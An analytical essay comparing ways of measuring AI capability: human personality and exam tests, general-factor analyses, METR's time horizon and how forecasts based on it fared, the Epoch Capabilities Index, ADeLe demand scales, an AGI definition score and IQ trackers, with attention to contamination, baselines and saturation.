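Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality-test statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when GPT-4 took the whole test 100 times. With standardized scores, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variation among people and about 6 percent among GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's answers to the statement depended almost as much on neuroticism.

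This is weak evidence about exams because personality statements, unlike exam questions such as integrals, have no right answers. The 100 "subjects" were also runs of one model, so their answers differed mainly through randomness in how it chooses words, rather than through differences between people, as in a human sample. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 never varied its answer to them.

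*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes stronger evidence from an earlier study of three models. The models tended to agree both with statements that indicate a trait and with statements that indicate its opposite, which shifted answers by up to 1.5 points on the test's scale. Their answers also didn't group into five traits the way people's answers do. Some of the usual checks of internal consistency still gave good results, so a researcher who relied on them would have missed the problem.

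A model can match the human average for a trait without having the trait. In one sample, the human averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many statements are scored in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to every statement also scores near the middle.

Some researchers think this standard is too strict. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) points out that personality tests often fail invariance checks between human populations too, and calls the checks irrelevant for judging what models can do. The failures between human populations are a good reason not to dismiss a model's answers just because it failed such a check. But they also make some comparisons between groups of people doubtful, and they don't make comparisons between models and people any safer.

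A better defense of human tests is that, even if the scores don't measure traits in models, they can still rank models and predict results on tasks that resemble the test. Sühr and colleagues accept much of this. They cite work in which researchers collected new test images for two well-known image benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy changed but their ranking hardly did. GPT-4's exam marks were similarly useful.

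Sühr and colleagues reply that rankings stay stable only among models trained on the same data. People learn from very different material, so a model that beats them on one task may lose to them on the next. This is a strong objection to statements like "the model has reached graduate level", which rank models and people together. But Sühr and colleagues go too far when they call specific accuracy figures "essentially meaningless". The best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 7 to over 90 percent in about three years, a gain far too large to disappear on a fresh set of similar problems.

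### Human abilities as labels for models

If human abilities describe models well, different tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order. Zan, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025), using the scores of more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks. They labeled each benchmark with the human ability it was supposed to test, such as summarization or mathematical reasoning. In a school, similarly, mathematics tests probably measure mathematical ability if the same pupils come top in every one, and probably don't if the order changes each time.

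The researchers compared each pair of benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation r, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They converted r into a distance, d = √(2(1 − r)), and used a program to group nearby benchmarks. A correlation of 0.88 gives a distance of 0.49, and a correlation of 0.06 gives 1.37. The table shows results for 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

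| Human ability | How the benchmarks grouped |
|---|---|
| Taking exams | All six in one group; r above 0.7 among five of them |
| Mathematical reasoning | Both together; r = 0.86 |
| Coding | Both together; r = 0.78 |
| Common-sense reasoning | Two together; the third had r = 0.20 and 0.06 with them |
| Applying knowledge | Two separate pairs |
| Summarization | Three benchmarks in three groups |

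It was thus fairly reliable to describe these models as "good at exams", but not as "good at summarizing". Zan and colleagues note that understanding, analyzing and summarizing a text are closely related skills in people, but the models' scores on these skills fell into separate groups. Someone choosing a model to summarize documents would have learned little from its reading-comprehension score, though it would be reasonable to infer a job applicant's summarizing ability from theirs.

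The study compares the models' results with a classification of human abilities, but it has no human scores to show whether people's results on the same 37 benchmarks would follow that classification. The summarization tests also differ in language, although the two Chinese ones did not group together either. The labels may not apply to larger models. Among 30 models with 10 to 20 billion parameters, the knowledge tests joined into one group and the understanding tests no longer grouped together. Zan and colleagues had too few models above that size to draw conclusions about them, and the leading models are probably much larger.

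### One general factor

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a *general factor*, a single number for each person that accounts for as much of the variation in all the scores as possible.

Scores on different tests are even more strongly correlated in models than in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) examined 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

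Noise explains perhaps half of the difference. A person may be tired or upset on the day of a test, and such noise lowers correlations. Dividing a correlation by the tests' reliability, which is 1 for a test without noise, corrects for this. The paper puts the reliability of human intelligence subtests at about 0.75 to 0.80, which raises the human correlations to between 0.56 and 0.67. The models' tests had a typical reliability of 0.97, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.75.

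However, the models' abilities were organized differently from human ones. The researchers had sorted the tests into four human abilities, including fluid reasoning and reading, but a statistical model with these four groups produced impossible values. A test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a story, classed as fluid reasoning, correlated more strongly with a sentence-completion test classed as reading (0.95) than with an elementary mathematics test also classed as fluid reasoning (0.45).

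Models can have uneven abilities even when a strong general factor underlies their scores. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 percent on an exam and complete 2, 8 and 14 percent of a set of freelance projects. The correlation is perfect, since each 20-point gain on the exam goes with a 6-point gain on the projects. Yet the best model, which scores 90 percent on the exam, fails to complete 86 percent of the projects. The general factor can predict which model will do better on a new test, but predicting how a model will compare with people requires testing people as well.

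The factor may also reflect little more than the resources that went into each model. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so scores on different tests would rise together even if size improved each ability separately. Kearns (2025) investigated this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions. The tasks included detecting sarcasm and naming the shape that a piece of code draws.

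The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted. Model size therefore explains some of the correlation. The rest could reflect differences in training text rather than intelligence, because models of the same size also differ in the amount and quality of the text they learned from.

Kearns then compared several statistical models. In the simplest, a single factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. His own let an AI model's size influence every ability and used an S-shaped curve to allow for guessing and for scores near the maximum. In that version, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. He sees the single dominant factor largely as a stand-in for size. But a version with the curve and without size gave nearly the same result, 41, 37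 and 14 percent. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split mainly because of the curve, and how "general" the AI models' ability looks depends on how the statistical model treats guessing and high scores.

He also tested whether the abilities he estimated could predict new results, which matters more for forecasting. He left out one task at a time, fitted the prediction to the lower-scoring 80 percent of models, and predicted the scores of the rest.

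| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters alone | 3.56 |
| Earlier method, using scores on the other tasks | 1.47 |
| Kearns's method, using scores on the other tasks and size | 1.16 |

Scores on related tasks predicted performance much better than model size did, which supports the modest defense of benchmarks. The advantage of Kearns's method over the earlier one was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from a single task. All 19 tasks also use multiple-choice questions and come from one benchmark, so the result shows little about predicting how well models do at work.

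The general factor may be getting weaker. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured it on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. It accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onward. He suggests that reasoning models are more specialized, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Saturation could also explain the decline, because once most models score above 90 percent on a test, the remaining differences are largely chance and no longer match those on other tests.

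### Questions that are hard for people

Examiners set harder questions to find the stronger candidates. A high mark is impressive because it usually means the candidate solved problems most others could not. If these questions are no harder for a model than the rest, a high mark does not show that it is strong in the same sense.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared the difficulty of exam questions for students and for 21 models. The students' results came from field tests. More than 300 medical students, for example, had tried each of 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam. For the models, the researchers estimated the difficulty βᵢ of each question with the formula

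P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − βᵢ)))

where θ is the ability of the model. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. They then ranked the questions by difficulty for students and for models and compared the two orders.

| Exam | Rank correlation | All questions that over 90% of models solved | Hardest third for people that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
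| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On the medical exam, nearly all the models solved 70 percent of the hardest questions and about 78 percent of the others. Questions that separated good medical students from average ones hardly distinguished between the models. In mathematics, the hard questions were harder for models too, but about a third of them were easy for nearly every model.

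The correlation of 0.13 probably exaggerates the mismatch. At most two of the 21 models failed any question in the third column, so their order of difficulty depends on one or two wrong answers per question. Other studies have found closer agreement. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models can reproduce much of the human order of difficulty, but that the agreement varies widely between subjects and tests.

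Li and colleagues also looked for the opposite mismatch, questions in the easiest third for people that most models failed. They found almost none. The share was zero on the medical and SAT reading exams and 1.3 percent in SAT mathematics. Uneven ability therefore hardly shows up within these exams, which fits Davis's point that examiners leave out what every person already knows.

### Contamination and the multiple-choice format

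Contamination raises a model's apparent level. If a model has memorized the answers to a share m of the questions and solves a share p of the others, its score is m + (1 − m)p, which is m(1 − p) higher than it would be without memorization. Weaker models therefore gain more. With a tenth of the questions memorized, a model that would otherwise score 30 percent gains seven points, while one that would score 90 percent gains one.

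But contamination cannot explain every high score. GPT-4 did better on the LSAT questions that OpenAI did not find in the model's training data, and newer models scored well on the University of Tokyo's exam on the days students first sat it.

Neither result rules out contamination elsewhere. In the study by Li and colleagues, the small model Llama 2 7B scored 23 percent in SAT mathematics, about what guessing among four options would give, and 71 percent on the medical licensing questions. Medicine may suit a model trained on a wide range of text, but such an unusual score would also be expected if some of the questions had appeared in its training data. Developers can also raise scores without copying any questions by training a model on the same type of task, and a search for matching text would not detect this.

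Guessing raises the scores of both people and models on multiple-choice questions, and it helps more when there are fewer options. The tasks that Kearns analyzed had from two to 19 options, so a model that guessed every answer would score about 50 percent on the two-option task and 5 percent on the 19-option one. A model that scored 60 percent could answer about 20 percent of the questions without guessing in the two-option task, and about 58 percent in the 19-option one. Guessing favors models over people only if people leave questions blank. The software that scored Kearns's models always took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so no model could leave a blank.

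Models may gain a bigger advantage from choosing an answer instead of writing one. Compared with first-time bar exam candidates, GPT-4 ranked 37 percentile points higher on the multiple-choice half than on the written half, though differences in how graders marked its essays may account for some of the gap. Multiple choice can also work against models. Sühr and colleagues cite a finding that changing the order of the options can lower a model's score on MMLU, although the order should not affect a measure of knowledge.

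### Wording and language

The wording of a question or instruction can raise or lower a model's score. Better prompts and settings raised GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam by almost nine percentage points. A tester who tries many prompts and publishes the best result therefore raises the model's apparent level, unless the human candidates also had several attempts. A clumsy prompt or an answer format that the model does not follow lowers it.

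Translation has larger effects on individual questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how difficult the same questions were for models in English and in other languages, after adjusting for overall differences between the languages. On average, 32 percent of the questions in MMLU and 48 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty. In Swahili, the figure for MMLU was 69 percent. Averaged over all the questions, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

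Some questions became harder and others easier relative to the rest, so many of these changes could cancel out in a total score. A poor translation can also change how hard a question is for people. But a bilingual student who can add up the price of three shirts in English can nearly always do so in her other language, and an examiner would not expect such large changes in which questions she finds hard.

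*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites a study in which the same model could return almost opposite profiles on personality tests when researchers paraphrased the prompt. Exam answers are probably more stable, because rewording a question doesn't change its correct answer.

### Who makes up the human baseline

A model's apparent level also depends on the people it is compared with, and using a small group can make that level look too high or too low. The doctoral student in the human baseline for MATH got 40 percent on only 20 problems, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 19 to 64 percent. So a model that scored 50 percent in 2022 could have been well above or well below him.

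A model looks better when compared with weak candidates. GPT-4's best bar exam percentile, for example, came from a comparison with a group that included many people retaking the exam. A model looks worse when compared with unusually strong candidates, or when the human baseline keeps only the questions that the experts answered well, as GPQA's highest baseline does.

Low motivation lowers the human score and so raises the model's apparent level. Suppose careful participants score 70 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, but a quarter of an unpaid group clicks at random and scores 25 percent. The group's average falls to about 59 percent (0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 25). A model that scores 62 percent would beat this "human baseline" while doing worse than the typical participant who tried.

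## Other scales and how well they forecast

Ideally, a scale that replaces school levels would have equal steps, lead to testable forecasts, make sense to people outside the field, and show where a model is weak. Equal steps are the hardest to get. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, and argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit like that. If so, questions such as whether progress is speeding up have no firm answer on any existing scale, though some scales are still much more useful than others.

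### Task length in human working time

METR's time horizon is measured in familiar units, minutes and hours. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

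METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time people take on each task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4)). Each model attempts each task six times.

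METR fits a curve to the results to estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is higher for better models, and β is how quickly success falls with length. At p = 50 percent the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β). With invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 and time in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 26 minutes.

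Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. The people METR times have never seen the project before, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so the horizon also does not mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in two hours. Success also varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

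### Two doubling times

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The table extends each trend by a year from Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR estimated at 320 minutes (5.3 hours). A horizon H that doubles every d days grows to H × 2^(365/d) in a year.

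| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The fastest trend gives a horizon almost five times as long as the slowest after one year, and 22 times as long after two. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. After a year, the lowest starting point with the slowest trend gives a horizon of 10 hours, and the highest starting point with the fastest trend gives 209 hours.

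The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The newer set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper.

Long horizons are the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, so the rest rely on estimates. The best models also solve most of the long tasks, so the point where their success falls to 50 percent lies beyond most of the data. Suppose that the 30 longest tasks all take eight hours and that β is again 0.6. Solving 24 of them instead of 21 would then raise a model's horizon from about 21 hours to about 40. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026)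 it called the new set nearly saturated only weeks after releasing it.

The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human task times affect METR's results. METR treats these times as exact, although they often come from a few attempts and leave out people who failed. Several ways of allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent. Individual models' horizons were much less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon, unless METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

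Even if horizons were measured exactly, the same proportional increase would be easier at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for models. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so some of the fast growth since then may come from models moving through the range where gains are easier.

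### How the forecasts have fared

On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted the longest 50 percent horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent speedup was real.

In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Even with a doubling time of 89 days, growth from 5.3 to 12 hours should have taken about three and a half months. The estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, each at least once. By early March, Cotra had called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities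 (again)* (2026) and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The tasks Cotra had in mind can't fairly test either of her forecasts, because they reliably measure only up to 16 hours, and nearly all of her January range and all of her March guess lie above that. She foresaw this, and she also doubted that the concept would still work for projects of several weeks. A team can split a month-long project into smaller pieces, though it can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If models could also split up long projects, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects. She thought this would probably not work completely, because planning the division can itself take months.

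OpenAI's records of real research tasks, which rely on estimates of how long the tasks take people, are a separate check. In a November update, OpenAI reported how often its agents succeeded without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents still succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50 percent horizon on this work was probably no more than about three hours. That is far below the 16 hours at which METR's tasks stop being reliable. Naam had already pointed out this gap, and argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is widening, because the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

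The gap is hard to dispute. METR chooses self-contained tasks that a program can mark, and it has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. The case against the trend is weaker. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task at which they succeeded about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. This comparison is also rough, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

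The type of work mattered as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models, so an estimate based only on the average time horizon would have been wrong for both.

On November 20, METR updated its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update's title describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The original time horizon could not have predicted these failures, because its tasks hardly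 tested judgment.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. A program searches for the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce the known scores. The formula that Li and colleagues applied to exam questions is fitted the same way, but with a difficulty for each question instead of each benchmark.

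An invented example shows why this helps with saturation. On an old benchmark, model A scores 50 percent and model B scores 88 percent, which puts B two units above A on the formula's scale. A third model, C, is too good for the old benchmark to measure. On a harder benchmark, B scores 12 percent and C scores 50 percent, so C is two units above B. If both benchmarks separate models equally sharply, C is four units above A, even though nobody has tested A and C on a benchmark that suits both.

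Nguyen and Fithian point out that this method makes Epoch AI's index harder to interpret than METR's scale, which is tied to human working time. The index has no outside reference, so a gain of ten points does not correspond to any particular task that the model could not do before. In the example, if the harder benchmark consists of mathematics, C's lead over B is poor evidence that C can edit a podcast.

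The index is better suited to measuring the pace of progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A forecaster could predict another 14 points for 2027, and anyone could check it a year later, but an employer could not use the forecast to decide which jobs to plan for.

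Even the measured pace of progress depends on which models are included. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled was based on the company's own version of the index, which had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, according to The Indian Express. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that public models alone could also fit an unchanged rate with one jump at Claude Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on models that Anthropic had not released.

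According to the same commentary, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, his forecast was too low, as were the 2021 forecasts for the MATH benchmark.

### Matching a task to a model

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start with a different question, whether a given model will succeed at a particular task. An average score is a poor guide to this. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8 percent on a popular mathematics competition, but that average doesn't show how its chance of success differs between the easiest question and the hardest.

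Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates every task on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorized a familiar one, and how much there is to do. Ten simple additions are no harder to understand than one, but they give more chances to make a mistake. Zhou and colleagues separately rate how easy the answer is to guess.

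Each of the 18 scales starts at 0, for a task that does not need the ability. Written descriptions and examples define the levels, so a language model can rate tasks. For example, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave, and then sees Anne move it to a box. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

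To measure a model, a tester runs it on thousands of rated questions and looks at how its success falls as the demand on each scale rises. This gives the model an ability level on each of the scales used to rate the tasks. In an example from the paper, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands a level of 4 on the second ability and the model has only 2. Comparing the totals would suggest that it will succeed, because its levels add up to 9 and the task's demands to only 5.

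Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer each question correctly. They report that it did better than two less transparent kinds of predictor, one using numerical summaries of the question's text and the other using a language model trained further for this purpose. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data. People want a school level to support this kind of prediction, because the tasks an employer sets usually differ from those on the exam.

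The ratings also show that many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability their makers wanted to test, or required other abilities as well. The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size, while writing out their reasoning improved their logic and, more surprisingly, their understanding of other minds.

ADeLe predicts how an existing model will do on a new task, so using it to forecast how next year's models will do would first require forecasting their 18 abilities. The first version puts everything from level 5 upwards in a single category, which may be too coarse for models that solve open mathematical problems, although Zhou and colleagues say that their scales do not saturate because the levels have no upper limit in principle. The order of the levels is clear, but they are defined by verbal descriptions, so the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from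 3 to 4.

### The educated adult and the IQ score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide this standard into ten areas worth 10 percent each, so a score of 100 percent means AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
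| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The separate scores are much more informative than the label "PhD-level expert". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, the weakness Patel noticed when he compared models with new employees.

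Extending the total score in a straight line gives a bad forecast. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so at that rate the total would reach 100 percent in early 2029. But 10 of those 30 points came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already has the maximum score. Three areas, including long-term storage, did not improve at all. The total cannot pass 90 percent until storage improves, and the calculation doesn't show when that will happen.

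Equal weights are also a convenience, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to reward breadth, not because a point for speed is worth as much as a point for reasoning. Full marks in mathematics require only the level of an educated adult, so the score cannot distinguish GPT-5 from later models that settled famous conjectures. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. Because they adapted human test batteries, the doubts about measurement invariance also apply here.

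IQ trackers also reduce ability to a single number. In July 2026, 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* reported that several versions of GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on a private test by the website Tracking AI, and that Claude Fable 5 had scored 130. The test's questions are kept offline, which reduces the risk that models have seen them in training. Models had already scored above 140 on a similar public test.

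An IQ of 136 is a rank among people. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 120 scores higher. A reader couldn't tell from Claude Fable 5's score of 130 that it completed only about one in six freelance projects that same month. The article itself notes that the test doesn't measure factual reliability, tool use or performance in a real job.

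IQ scores were also a poor measure of recent progress. According to the article, the leading models' scores had stayed just below 130 for the previous year. During that year, models went from gold at the Mathematical Olympiad to results worthy of a top journal.

Hector Zenil of King's College London objects to using human standards at all. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he argues that most tests check whether a machine behaves like an intelligent person. His own test measures how well a system finds a short rule behind a sequence and uses it to predict what follows. Newer models did worse on it than older ones, and he concludes that developers are optimizing for human-style tests. That is possible, but it does not explain the models' new mathematical results, which were not answers to test questions. His test may measure something real, but it is not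 much use for forecasting scientific results, because models' scores on it fell as those results improved.

### Comparing the scales

The table compares the alternatives with school levels on the four points from the start of the section.

| Scale | Equal steps | Forecasts someone can check | Meaning for lay readers | Uneven ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School levels | No | Only with a named test | Immediate, but too broad | Hidden |
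| METR's time horizon | In hours, but not in difficulty | Yes, up to about 16 hours on the 2026 tasks | Clear after a short explanation | Hidden in one number |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Not shown | Yes, in points | Very little | Hidden |
| ADeLe | Not shown | Yes, for single tasks but not for dates | Clear one scale at a time | Shown on 18 scales |
| "Definition of AGI" | No | Yes, but with only two models to extrapolate from | Clear, though the total misleads | Shown in ten areas |
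| IQ | No | Yes, on the test itself | Immediate, but misleading | Hidden |

Equal steps matter less than the others if the forecast names a task and a date. "By December 2027, a model will complete half of these 100 tasks" is easy to check even if the tasks don't increase evenly in difficulty. METR's horizon is the closest of the six to this kind of forecast. The pace it predicted was fairly accurate, but it suggested that models could do much longer real work than they could.

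A forecaster could improve on a single time horizon by giving separate horizons for different kinds of work. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A company that wants a model to monitor its training runs needs a different forecast from one that wants the same model to write new code for its servers.
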